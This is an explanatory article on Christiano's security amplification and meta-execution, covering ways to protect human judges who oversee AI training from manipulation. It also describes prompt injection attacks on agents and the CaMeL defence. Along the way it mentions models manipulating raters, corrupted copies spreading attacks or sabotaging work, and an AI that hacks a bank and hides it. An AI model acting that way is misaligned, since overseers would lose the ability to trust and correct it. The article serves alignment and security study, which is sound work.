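# Security amplification: whether very short inputs protect human judges from manipulation

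## Background: why a human judge can be a weak point

In 2016, the artificial intelligence (AI) alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed security amplification as a way to make human judgment harder to manipulate in AI systems that depend on it. It replaces one person who reads everything with a large group of copies of that person, each of which sees only a tiny piece of the material. In practice, the copies would be of a model that imitates the person.

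*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines AI alignment as the task of ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. Many alignment proposals rely on people to show what humans want by answering questions, demonstrating tasks or rating what a model does. A person in this role is the judge, though much of the literature says "overseer". If somebody can trick or frighten the judge, any system that learns from the judge is at risk too.

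### Learning from approval

A learning system needs a training signal that measures how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, but a person has to demonstrate good driving or judge the model's attempts because no program can score whether a car drives "well". Other tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, are beyond human scale. Nobody can take in enough of the material to judge the work directly, and waiting for the results is slow (ten years, in the paper's transit example).

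When the real goal is out of reach like this, developers often settle for a proxy. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and correlates fairly well with long-term benefit to society. A model trained by trial and error to maximize this number may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

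A judge's rare mistakes matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose a judge badly misrates only one plan in a million, giving a harmful plan a higher mark than any sound plan could earn. A system that draws a thousand plans at random and keeps the one with the highest mark has about a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful one. With the same judge, a system that draws ten million has a chance above 99.99 per cent. Real training is worse than random drawing because it moves the model towards whatever earned high marks before, so it can reach the misjudged plans in far fewer tries. The example assumes that the judge overrates harmful plans. Sometimes underrating good plans is a much smaller problem, since the result is that some of them are wasted.

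In 2016, Christiano had in mind mistakes caused by trickery, threats, bugs in the user interface through which the person gives a judgment, and "snow-crash-style weirdness". The last refers to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which looking at a certain image damages the viewer's mind. He expected such weak spots because experience in computer security shows that complicated systems typically have many vulnerabilities, on the human side as well as the machine side. A text that scrambles a reader's goals is speculation, and flashing lights that set off seizures are about the nearest thing to it in real life. But the argument does not depend on such a text, since people fall for tricks and give in to threats every day, and software has bugs.

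### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Suppose someone gives the judge a hundred-page design document and asks for the largest risks of carrying out the design. The document has ten chapters of ten pages. The judge asks ten copies of themselves for the largest risks in one chapter each, and each of those copies asks ten more copies about one page each. The page copies read their pages and report the risks they find. Each chapter copy compares ten short answers and passes on the worst risks, and the judge does the same with the answers from the ten chapters. That makes 111 copies, counting the judge, and none of them has read more than one page or ten short answers.

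Amplification combines many copies of an agent, each doing a small part, into a group that does better than one copy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure where a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the design-document example, M would be the assistant that the judge consults about each chapter.

If the copies may consult further copies without limit, the result is HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano introduced it in January 2016 with the example of Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody can build this, but Christiano offered it as the best precise specification he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", while acknowledging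 that it had plenty of problems.

Running the whole tree for every question is expensive. A thousand-page document with one more layer of copies would take 1,111 of them. Distillation gets around the cost by training one faster model to give the answers that the slow group would give. Christiano and colleagues alternate the two steps and call the procedure iterated amplification. Applied to the document, it would go roughly like this:

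1. The model starts out useless. The judge answers questions about single pages alone, and the model learns to imitate those answers.
2. The judge now takes on a whole chapter by putting ten page-sized questions to the model and combining the replies. The model learns to produce the combined answer in one go.
3. The judge takes on the whole document by asking the model about ten chapters, and the model learns to imitate that as well.

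At every stage the judge with helpers is a bit better than the model alone, which gives the model something to learn from. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the judge would do. The tree only produces training examples, so the finished model may learn to deal with a document as a whole instead of working the way the team did. Any weak spots that arise during this learning are a separate problem, which Christiano sets aside when he discusses security amplification.

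In 2018 Christiano and his co-authors tested the training loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after someone applies a fixed reshuffling of 64 items *k* times. The question can be split by halving: to find the result of 2*k* reshuffles, ask for the result of *k*, then ask for *k* more starting from there. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The results are encouraging for the loop. But a hand-written program took the place of the human, and the paper acknowledges that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real questions. They also did not test whether a human judge can be manipulated,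 because the program could not be.

### What the copies inherit

Rohin Shah writes in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that reasoning learned from people is attractive because an amplified human should keep the original human's desirable properties, such as good habits in forming beliefs. By the same logic, the amplified human should also keep the undesirable ones.

If an argument would persuade the judge to approve a harmful plan, then approval is the correct prediction for a model that imitates the judge, and nothing in the training discourages it. A model trained to win the judge's approval is rewarded for finding the argument. Christiano concluded that any competent imitator of a person will behave badly on the inputs that make the person behave badly. Better imitation does not help and may even hurt, since a crude copy might happen not to share the person's weakness.

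Adding more copies does not obviously help either. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* separates two ways in which a copy of himself might stop cooperating. The first is a random lapse, such as an irresistible urge, one day in a million, to see the world destroyed. A group can outvote such lapses. If three copies fail independently with probability one in a million, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. The second is what he calls an attack, a situation that would consistently cause him to misbehave. For example, a clever argument might convince a copy that wrecking the group's work is the right thing to do. If ten copies read the same argument, all ten will be convinced, so a majority vote among them offers no more protection than a single copy's judgment.

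### Wei Dai's comparison with machine learning

In the December 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (GreaterWrong, 2018), Wei Dai, a regular participant in online discussions of AI alignment, argued that machine learning offers a discouraging precedent for how common such inputs might be. The argument draws on two well-known faults of trained models, adversarial examples and distributional shift. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021) describes how an adversarial example, made by a small, carefully crafted change to an image, can cause a neural network to misclassify it with high confidence. Distributional shift occurs when a model is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, a model that learned to spot bone tumours on one hospital's X-rays may have relied on a colour tint peculiar to that hospital's machine, and would then fail on X-rays from another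 hospital.

Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of similar faults. Even a well-meaning AI might trigger them by putting people in situations so new that their values give more or less random answers, or by inventing pleasures they cannot resist. While trying to find out what people like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at someone's sincere request. Dai thought deliberate manipulation was worse, because the attacker has the easier job. An AI can learn to change a target's views because it is easy to check whether the target has adopted the desired ones. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that as a goal.

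*Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, illustrates this way of thinking with a passage that compares a person to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Dai said that he had thought humans go wrong in rare edge cases, but the comparison led him to think that they probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it.

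Several people in the discussion doubted that the comparison between humans and image models goes so far. Shah pointed out that humans can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they do and don't know, which should help them notice when an input is trying to fool them. He expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but was less sure about careful reasoning. Explicit reasoning has worked for people far outside the environment in which they evolved, while image models fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that this often protects people from manipulation by others. The check fails when both err in the same direction, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human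 manipulators had already succeeded, and expected a stronger optimiser to succeed more often. Shah agreed on balance that persuasive but wrong arguments are a fair counterpart to adversarial examples, though he still found this less obvious than Dai did.

Christiano asked what the analogy added. He thought hardly anyone disputed that people behave badly on some inputs. He also thought that both the details of the problem and the available remedies look quite different for people than for neural networks. Another participant wondered what it could mean for a person's values to be mistaken. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a cat a toaster, but there is no comparable standard for checking values. Dai had no formal reply, only the intuition that it is not worth maximising what someone's values happen to yield far outside the region where they make sense.

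That last puzzle is less pressing for a judge inside an alignment scheme, because what the same person would say with more time and no outside pressure provides a rough standard. HCH was Christiano's attempt to make such a standard exact, so it would be awkward if HCH were open to the same attacks. The exchange leaves open how many bad inputs there are. Shah's point about explicit reasoning is a good reason to doubt that human judgment is as brittle as an image classifier. It is a weaker reason to trust a judge against a system that can try millions of arguments, because a handful of bad inputs would be enough for that system to succeed.

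Christiano later distinguished two roles that people play in iterated amplification. They train the system to reason cooperatively, and later they are the users the finished system helps. Much of what Dai feared, such as addictive technology and corrupted values, threatens people as users, and changing how the judges read will not protect them from it. For people as trainers, Christiano assumed that most human weaknesses will persist and that designers should use people in a way that is robust to those weaknesses.

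He does this by asking very little of each person. A single page of the design document still has plenty of room for a trick or a threat, so the pieces have to be much smaller, perhaps a sentence or a few words, with other copies handling the rest. A copy might only have to say whether one short sentence mentions a cost. The judge then has to be trustworthy only about very small judgments like that one, and no longer about long documents and clever arguments.

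## What security amplification claims

Christiano defines the task in terms of policies, where a policy is any rule that turns inputs into outputs. A judge who reads a plan and says yes or no is following a policy, as is a model that imitates the judge. Security amplification is the task of using a policy A, along with any other available tools, to build a new policy A⁺ for which inputs that cause bad behaviour are many times harder to find. A⁺ may be far slower than A. Christiano suggested one second for A and one day for A⁺, which is enough time to run A 86,400 times in sequence and many more times in parallel.

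He defined "bad behaviour" loosely, as failing "to do even roughly what we want", and expected people to choose narrower definitions for particular uses.

### Why the measure is difficulty of search

Christiano measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the judge fail. Counting failures on random inputs can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. Suppose a judge approves anything that appears to come from their employer. Almost no random text looks like a message from an employer, so the judge would rarely fail this test, but a con artist would discover the flaw in an afternoon. A judge can be secure by Christiano's measure even if bad inputs exist, as long as finding one would take more time than anyone has.

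Christiano would settle for a system that withstands attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power can produce. He did not ask for protection against an unlimited attacker, who could always break the system's physical security instead. Dai doubted that this limit makes the job any easier. The two ways he knew of to secure a computer system were to prove that it is secure and to find the holes before the attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", and looking for holes fails against anyone slightly better at finding them. Christiano hoped for a third way, a procedure that makes weaknesses harder to exploit without anyone having to find them.

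Each round of the procedure has to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of computing to find an attack on the original judge, and each round adds another 1,000. After ten rounds the attacker needs 11,000 hours, which eleven computers can finish in six weeks. If each round doubles the time instead, the attacker needs about a million hours after ten rounds and about a trillion after thirty. Developers cannot make up for small gains by running thousands of rounds, because every round ends with training a new model.

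The procedure also needs a fairly secure judge to begin with, because it relies on copies of that judge. If one message in a hundred makes a copy misbehave, a group that exchanges a thousand messages will encounter about ten such messages even without an attacker. If the rate is one in a billion, the same group has only a one-in-a-million chance of encountering any. Christiano thought that humans are secure enough to start with, meaning that someone can set up a human judge whom other humans cannot reliably exploit. This is plausible for a careful, well-briefed person in a controlled setting, but much less so for someone reading email at home, as the success of ordinary fraud shows.

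### Reliability, capability and informed oversight

Christiano treats security amplification as one of several related problems. Another, reliability amplification, deals with random failures. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed, describes it as combining agents that answer a question correctly some of the time, say 80 per cent, so that the group is right with arbitrarily high probability. If eleven such agents vote on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, so in Christiano's version three copies of an agent discuss the task, each propose an action, and then vote on the proposals.

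Voting makes things worse when most copies fail on the same input. Suppose a clever argument for sabotage convinces any one copy of Christiano nine times in ten. If eleven copies vote, the majority chooses sabotage about 99.97 per cent of the time. If the argument convinces every copy, as in the earlier example of ten, the vote is unanimous.

Security amplification and voting complement each other. If security amplification leaves an attack working only occasionally and by luck, voting can prevent most of the remaining successes. Security amplification therefore only has to stop attacks that succeed with substantial probability.

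Capability amplification lets a group do things that one copy cannot. In Christiano's example, a model cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks the model how to measure solubility, and then how much of each substance will dissolve in a litre of water. The model's answers are 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together they answer a question the model could not answer alone, but they may be just as easy to threaten or deceive as before.

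Resisting manipulation is an ability, so in a broad sense capability amplification includes security amplification. Christiano expected the same mechanism to achieve both, but he treated them separately because one might be possible without the other and because security amplification requires less. Capability amplification has to improve the agent in every direction, while security amplification only has to raise some meaningful measure of how hard an attack is to find. Security amplification therefore doesn't require the agents to become more powerful over the rounds.

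A larger group can even be less safe than one copy. If an answer depends on ten smaller answers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being bad, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the result, it fails almost 10 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes a worse case, in which the first copy to become corrupted tries to spread the attack to the others. Adding copies makes it more likely that at least one becomes corrupted and starts this process.

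Informed oversight is the problem of rewarding a model correctly when the model may know things about its work that the judge does not. Arbital's *Informed oversight* notes that this can be difficult even for a judge who is smarter than the model. For example, if a model is asked for original art and copies an obscure painting, a judge who has never seen the painting may give the copy full marks. The judge is still trying to help but has missed a fact, so making the judge harder to corrupt would not solve the problem.

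Security amplification depends on a solution to informed oversight, because someone has to assess the new model during distillation. Christiano stated explicitly that security amplification does not protect a judge from the model that the judge is training. Skipping distillation would again require running the whole tree of copies for every question.

### Attacks and mistakes

Christiano's later argument uses a narrower idea of failure. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop cooperating with the person on the other end. Saunders gives blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments as possible examples, and describes the result as a judge who tries to sabotage the system. An agent that gives a wrong answer while still trying to help has only made a mistake. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) makes the same distinction using an assistant who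 buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant counts as aligned because it was trying to do what the person wanted, but was wrong about what that was.

The difference between incompetence and uncooperative behaviour matters less to the person who suffers the consequences. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai imagines asking an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into Dai's bank without leaving a trace, unaware that this is against Dai's morals. Christiano replied that this is a failure of competence, which a competent agent would probably avoid. It would become uncooperative behaviour if the AI hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise object, or if it weakened the usual ways for people to notice and correct what it does. In the same discussion, Saunders classed the example as uncooperative behaviour, because the AI had built a rough model of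 Dai's morals and then optimised for that model too hard. He thought a well-designed agent should know the danger of doing this.

Christiano cares more about attacks than about mistakes for a practical reason. A cooperative agent that makes a mistake will report what it did, accept correction and help to put things right, while an agent that has turned against its user will try to prevent the correction. He therefore hopes that a cooperative agent will tend to improve, as long as it starts out competent enough. This is a good reason to deal with attacks first, but it is weaker when a mistake is irreversible, and Dai argued that security amplification could make mistakes more common. A judge who sees only small pieces cannot use much of what people know about language and each other, so the AI cannot learn it from the judge.

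The narrower definition also leaves out one kind of manipulation. Suppose a judge reads a slick but false argument that a dam is safe and honestly reports that it is. The argument's writer got the approval they wanted, but the argument was not an attack in Christiano's later sense, because the judge cooperated with everyone throughout. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes a similar gap for users. An assistant might lead someone to drastic conclusions through reasoning the person approves of at every step, as a very capable human assistant might, and Christiano does not aim to prevent this. A group completely immune to attacks could therefore still approve a bad plan because someone had misled its members.

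### The argument in five premises

Christiano's later argument for why security amplification should be possible rests on five premises:

1. A group can answer a large query by breaking it into smaller ones, so that no member has to consider the whole.
2. There is a suitable measure of how complex a query is.
3. Every query above some basic level of complexity breaks down into pieces that are strictly simpler than the query itself.
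4. Every query at or below the basic level is safe, meaning that none of them is an attack.
5. If all the members of a group behave cooperatively, the group as a whole does too.

Christiano measures complexity in bits, and each extra bit makes a query half as likely to turn up by chance. As an invented example, suppose the simplest attack on one copy has a complexity of 40 bits, queries of 20 bits or less are too simple to break down, and each split removes at least 5 bits. A group receives a query of 44 bits, which could be an attack on any member who read it directly. The group splits it into pieces of at most 39 bits. No attack on one copy is that simple, so every member who handles a piece stays cooperative, and by the fifth premise the group does too. The same reasoning covers every query below 45 bits, so the simplest attack on the group has a complexity of at least 45 bits.

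The next round builds a group whose members are groups of this kind. The simplest attack on a member now has at least 45 bits, so the simplest attack on the new group has at least 50. After ten rounds, the simplest attack has at least 90 bits. Someone who tries queries at random needs 32 times as many attempts for every five extra bits, so a fixed gain in bits per round multiplies the difficulty, as the definition requires. A gain that shrank from round to round would not be enough, even if every piece were strictly simpler than the query it came from.

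All this depends on the simplest attack being more complex than the basic queries. Suppose instead that queries of 42 bits or less cannot be broken down, while the simplest attack still has 40 bits. The group cannot split that attack, so some copy has to receive it whole. Further rounds do not help, because they change neither number. The fourth premise is then false, and the group is no harder to attack than one person.

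The other premises can fail too. If a task cannot be broken down, either somebody must read all of it, including any attack it contains, or the group must leave it undone. Christiano chose to keep breaking tasks down and accept that the group will lose some abilities.

Checking whether the pieces are simpler than the whole requires a measure of complexity. Length is not a suitable measure, since a threat can be three words long. Christiano's measure is based on how likely a query is to come up in a harmless way, but it also needs to match what attackers find difficult. Messages that pretend to come from an employer may be rare among harmless queries and still be the first thing a con artist tries. Christiano wrote that his definition could not be the right one and expected somebody to find a better one.

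A group can also break a task down without making it simpler. A copy that has to judge whether an argument is sound might pass the whole argument to a second copy and ask the same question, which leaves the second copy with the task the first one avoided. For the third premise to hold, the pieces must leave out enough of the original query, and so must any questions the copies ask each other about how to split it.

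The first four premises concern the security of individual members, and the argument needs the fifth to reach a conclusion about the group. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example where the fifth fails. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, one set of agents proposes getting more views, and another set raises the view count by counting every view three times. Nobody has attacked any of these agents, and each is doing the job it was given. Christiano considered how to prevent such failures an important open question, but somewhat separate from his main concern, which was removing the human judge's weaknesses.

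### Weaknesses that come from training

The five premises describe the slow group, but users would normally deal with a model trained to imitate it. Even if all five hold, training can add new weaknesses. For example, the model might approve a dangerous plan because of an odd string of characters in the text, even though the group would correctly reject it. The model may also be unable to represent a fully secure policy, however well developers train it. At best, security amplification removes the weaknesses that came from the human and leaves a system as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it.

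FAR.AI's *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) raises a related concern about using models to help people supervise other models. These methods guard against inputs that fool only the human, but not against inputs that also fool the helping model.

Christiano looked mainly to adversarial training to deal with faults of this kind. In this method, a red team searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on them. Dai objected that a red team may miss classes of failure that another AI with different abilities could find. The method also needs a human judge to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophic failure, and Dai expected that some failures would be unrecognisable to any human.

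## Meta-execution: processing a text that nobody reads whole

The argument for security amplification begins with a group that can answer a query even though no member sees all of it. Christiano's procedure for this is meta-execution, in which copies of one agent handle a large text as a tree of small messages. Each copy opens the few messages it needs and passes the others on unread. A person can take the place of a copy, although Christiano assumed a digital agent that a computer can duplicate freely.

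### Messages, pointers and budgets

A message is text that may contain pointers, which are labels such as #1 that stand for other messages. A copy who sees a label does not see the message it stands for. For example, a copy might receive the request "sort the list #1", where #1 stands for a list of a thousand names. Opening #1 shows only something like "the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3", and the copy has to open #2 to read the first name. In this way, a tree of short messages can hold a text of any length. Pointers can also lead to other copies, so a copy who has read a word can stand in for it and answer questions about it.

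A copy can do four things:

- open a pointer and read the message behind it
- create a new copy of the agent
- send a message to a copy and read the reply
- finish the job by replying to whoever asked.

Christiano's *alba*, a small demonstration program, turns these operations into typed commands so that anyone can try being a copy. The command "view" opens a pointer, "ask" creates a copy and asks it a question, and "reply" ends the job. Another form of "ask" sends a follow-up question to a copy who has already answered. Putting part of a message in parentheses hides it behind a pointer. If a copy replies "the largest risk is (the pumps may fail)", the recipient sees only "the largest risk is #4". Christiano wrote the code to make the proposal precise, but warned that it had deal-breaking problems and would definitely not be aligned if powerful AI took the copies' place.

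Nobody can change a message once it exists. A copy who sorts the list #1 returns a pointer to a new, sorted list, and #1 still points to the old one. The same rule applies to the copies. After a copy answers a question, others can consult either the version who remembers the exchange or the version from just before it.

Christiano chose fixed messages because a shared memory that copies could overwrite would need rules about who may change what, and the agent would have to know all of those rules from the start. With fixed messages, a copy only has to work out an accurate and helpful reply to its question. Fixed messages also limit the damage from a corrupted copy, which can still put anything in its own reply but cannot alter what others already hold.

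A budget of operations keeps the process finite. The first copy might start with a billion, and opening a pointer or sending a message uses one. A copy who asks a question gives the recipient part of its remaining budget and gets back whatever the recipient doesn't use. A copy with nothing left must reply at once, even if only to report that the budget ran out and ask for more. A hostile text can therefore waste operations only until the group's budget runs out.

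### One sentence, seven copies

Suppose the group has to find out whether the sentence "No pumps failed" reports a breakdown. The table shows an invented run of the procedure. The real program renumbers the pointers for each copy, but the table uses the same numbers throughout.

| Copy | What the copy sees | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Does the sentence with words #1 report a breakdown?" | Leaves #1 closed and asks copy 2 what the sentence claims |
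| 2 | "What does the sentence with words #1 claim?" and, on opening #1, "the list #2, #3, #4" | Asks copies 3, 4 and 5 about one word each |
| 3 | "What does the word #2 mean?" and, on opening #2, "No" | Replies "a quantity, #5", with "none" behind #5 |
| 4 | "What does the word #3 mean?" and, on opening #3, "pumps" | Replies "a kind of thing, #6", with "machines that move liquid" behind #6 |
| 5 | "What does the word #4 mean?" and, on opening #4, "failed" | Replies "a past event, #7", with "stopped working" behind #7 |
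| 2 | The three replies, with #5, #6 and #7 closed | Replies "the claim that quantity #5 of the things #6 underwent the event #7" |
| 1 | That claim, with its pointers closed | Asks copy 6 about #7 and copy 7 about #5 |
| 6 | "Is the event #7 a breakdown?" and, on opening #7, "stopped working" | Replies "yes" |
| 7 | "Is the quantity #5 more than zero?" and, on opening #5, "none" | Replies "no" |
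| 1 | "Yes" and "no" | Replies "no" |

The group gets the right answer in 12 operations, six to open pointers and six to send messages. Copy 1 answers without learning that the sentence was about pumps, and no copy reads two of its words. The group still understood how the words fit together. A filter that looked for alarming words would have stopped at "failed" and given the wrong answer.

The example is easier than most real sentences because it leaves out ambiguity. "Pumps" can also mean shoes, and copy 4 cannot know which meaning is right. When Wei Dai asked how the procedure would find the meaning of a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children, Christiano sketched a method that keeps several possible meanings. The copies try every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, they ask for the most plausible meanings of both halves, and then which combinations make sense together.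 In the pump example, one copy would return both meanings, and another would judge that machines fail more often than shoes do.

The number of questions grows quickly with sentence length. A 20-word sentence can be cut in 19 places, and each resulting part has to be cut up in the same way. If the copies start afresh every time, they ask about 1.2 billion questions about the meanings of phrases alone. The sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so storing and reusing the answers saves nearly all of that work. Reuse is safe because the messages are fixed, and Christiano's code includes a simple component that stores what a copy did and consults the copy again only in a new situation. But his sketch reached only one of the two readings that Dai had in mind. He thought the other might require searching a very large database of sentences.

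Christiano intended to reach this level of detail gradually, over successive rounds of amplification. In an early round, the group might break a thousand-word message into sentences and let each copy read a whole sentence. A later round would break the sentences into words. By then a trained model would do the earlier group's work, so each round would only have to break the text down one level further.

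### What the indirection adds

In the pump example, copy 1 reads the whole question. That is harmless if a trusted person wrote it, but an attacker who can write the question can put the trick there. Meta-execution therefore always begins with the same question: "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" Here #1 stands for the agent's memory of earlier exchanges and #2 for everything the user typed, so the first copy sees the same words whatever the input is.

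Meta-execution adds what Christiano calls a level of indirection. In an ordinary question tree such as HCH, the person at the top receives the user's question and answers it. In meta-execution, copies of that person work out how an agent should respond to a question they have not yet read. They also decide how to break the question into parts, so they can treat it with suspicion before anyone reads much of it.

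The group's answer needs the reverse conversion, from a message that may be full of closed pointers to plain text for the user. A program asks the copies what string the agent should output, then what its first character is, then what remains after removing that character. It identifies each character by its numerical code, which it determines through yes-or-no questions such as whether the number is zero and whether it is odd. If it gets any other kind of answer, it asks again. If the program halves the number after each round, printing the word "no" takes about thirty such questions. The program also asks what state the agent should end up in, and that reply can stay a message because only other copies will open it.

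Liam Donovan asked what the indirection was for, and guessed that the tree of copies mainly makes the group more capable while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. This is roughly right, but pointers already provide some security without the indirection, as the pump example shows. The indirection extends the protection to the question itself. It also allows amplification to be repeated. In Christiano's code, the tree of copies takes and returns messages, while a person at a keyboard takes and returns ordinary text. Wrapping the tree in the fixed opening question and the output questions makes it behave like a single agent, which can then serve as a member of the next, larger group.

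### The magic phrase

Christiano's main example of an attack that meta-execution might stop is a magic phrase. He imagines an agent that fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", though neither the agent nor anyone else knows this. A sufficiently capable group might eventually discover the weakness and avoid it, but Christiano does not count that as a solution, because the procedure also has to protect a fairly weak agent.

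He then made the problem harder by supposing that the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. If the letters appeared one at a time, the agent might read "not playing so", wonder how the phrase ends, and fail before the last word was complete.

Pointers deal with the direct version of the attack. If someone sends the phrase to the group, the first copies handle only "the sentence with list of words #1". One copy reads "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire". The copy who reads "playing" has no particular reason to think of card games. Other copies assemble a description of the meaning, roughly that some person lacks a property, with closed pointers for the person and the property. The group can work with the sentence without any copy seeing or imagining the three words together.

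But the copies also write their own messages, and an attacker can try to make one of them write the phrase. A story about a woman who has just put away her cards might lead a copy to summarise what she is doing in exactly those words. Christiano's defence is to have the copies choose their wording at random, so the summary might instead say that she has finished her game or is busy with something else. Instead of just sending the phrase, the attacker then has to create a situation in which copies will probably write it even while deliberately varying their language.

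Suppose that a copy picks each of the three words at random from ten that would do equally well. An attacker who steers the group to exactly the right meaning gets the exact phrase once in a thousand messages on average. In a job with a thousand messages, the phrase has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once. But if three copies word every message independently and the majority decides, at least two of them have to produce the phrase in the same message, which happens in about 0.3 per cent of jobs. Christiano likewise relies on reliability amplification to handle the attacker's occasional successes.

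None of this helps if the trigger is a common phrase. Christiano's example is an agent that fails whenever it sees or thinks "one more". If those words turn up in one message in 200, a thousand-message job will contain them about five times even without an attacker. The copies cannot avoid the phrase because they do not know it is dangerous. Christiano was willing to give up on such an agent because it lacks the basic security that the procedure needs as a starting point.

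Rare triggers without good synonyms fall somewhere between these cases. A surname or the name of a chemical has no paraphrase that a copy could choose at random, and splitting a sentence into words leaves the trigger word whole. The group could split the word into letters and find it in a dictionary by comparing one letter at a time, but this would take far more work. A dangerous idea is even harder to handle, because every accurate paraphrase contains it. Christiano made the same point about persuasive arguments, which can't be made safe by changing how individual words are handled.

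Christiano thought that people could test much of this without any advanced AI. An experimenter would pick a simple idea, have a person play the copies, and check whether the person can make good decisions without encountering the idea, even when somebody designs the inputs to bring it up. Christiano had spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a project called dwimmer, and he came away significantly more optimistic about claims of this kind. This is modest evidence, because the project was meant to automate programming and he did not report trying to attack the system.

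### Christiano's change of mind

When he published the proposal in October 2016, Christiano was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the group's behaviour aligned. Even if it did work, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it made anything more secure. In a note he later added to the post, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

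Christiano does not explain in the note what had become clear, and he does not seem to have published his reasons elsewhere. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the comments on his *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed. He said there that an earlier comment had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals, but he believed that the scheme survived "in a slightly different form".

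The contest announcement also listed problems that he thought might make the approach fail. One was that some important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but also impossible to break down safely, which might make security amplification impossible. He later awarded $3,000 to a participant, eric_langlois, who argued that a group of individually safe members could still carry out an attacker's instructions.

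*Universality and security amplification* suggests what lowering the goals could mean. It still uses meta-execution to break queries down, but some abilities are lost. After enough rounds, a group that has to translate a French sentence may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, the process replaces the original judge with one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. This loss of ability may also have been the reason for his note, though that is a guess. It would fit the words "on its own", because a group that no longer knows French has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

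The idea then largely dropped out of discussion. Dai searched the forum LessWrong, found one passing reference in three years, and asked why people so rarely talked about security amplification and meta-execution any more. The question probably dates from 2022 or later, since Christiano's posts on both subjects appeared there in early 2019 and the search would otherwise have found them. Dai wondered whether people had stopped considering the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few for the number of approaches to alignment. The only person to reply, giving a personal view, said the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and thought such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

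That objection concerns the fifth premise, that cooperative members make a cooperative group. It applies to much of Christiano's work on amplification, so it does not explain why these two ideas in particular fell out of use. Christiano wrote that the proposal's only detailed procedure cannot work alone but did not explain why, which gives others little to build on.

### A relative in language-model agents

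Software engineers have since arrived at a similar design while working on prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a hostile email can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. This matters most for agents, which can send messages or spend money.

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program sits between them and gives the privileged model labels in place of content. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests a summary of item 1 (the email), receives the label "item 2" for the summary, and has the program display item 2. It passes on the label without seeing the text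 behind it, as copy 1 did with the sentence about pumps.

Isolating the planner does not protect the data that passes through the plan. Suppose the user wants to send a report to a colleague whose address is in some shared meeting notes. If an attacker has changed the address in the notes, the planner will send the report to the attacker. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this with a system called CaMeL. The planner writes its plan as a short program before anyone reads the untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before the report goes out, the interpreter can detect that the address comes from a document outsiders can edit, and block the message or ask the user.

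On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantee comes from how the interpreter restricts actions, so it does not depend on a model recognising an attack, but it is only as good as the rules about which data may go where. Some of the gap comes from tasks where the plan depends on what the text says, such as doing what an email asks, because the planner has not read the email.

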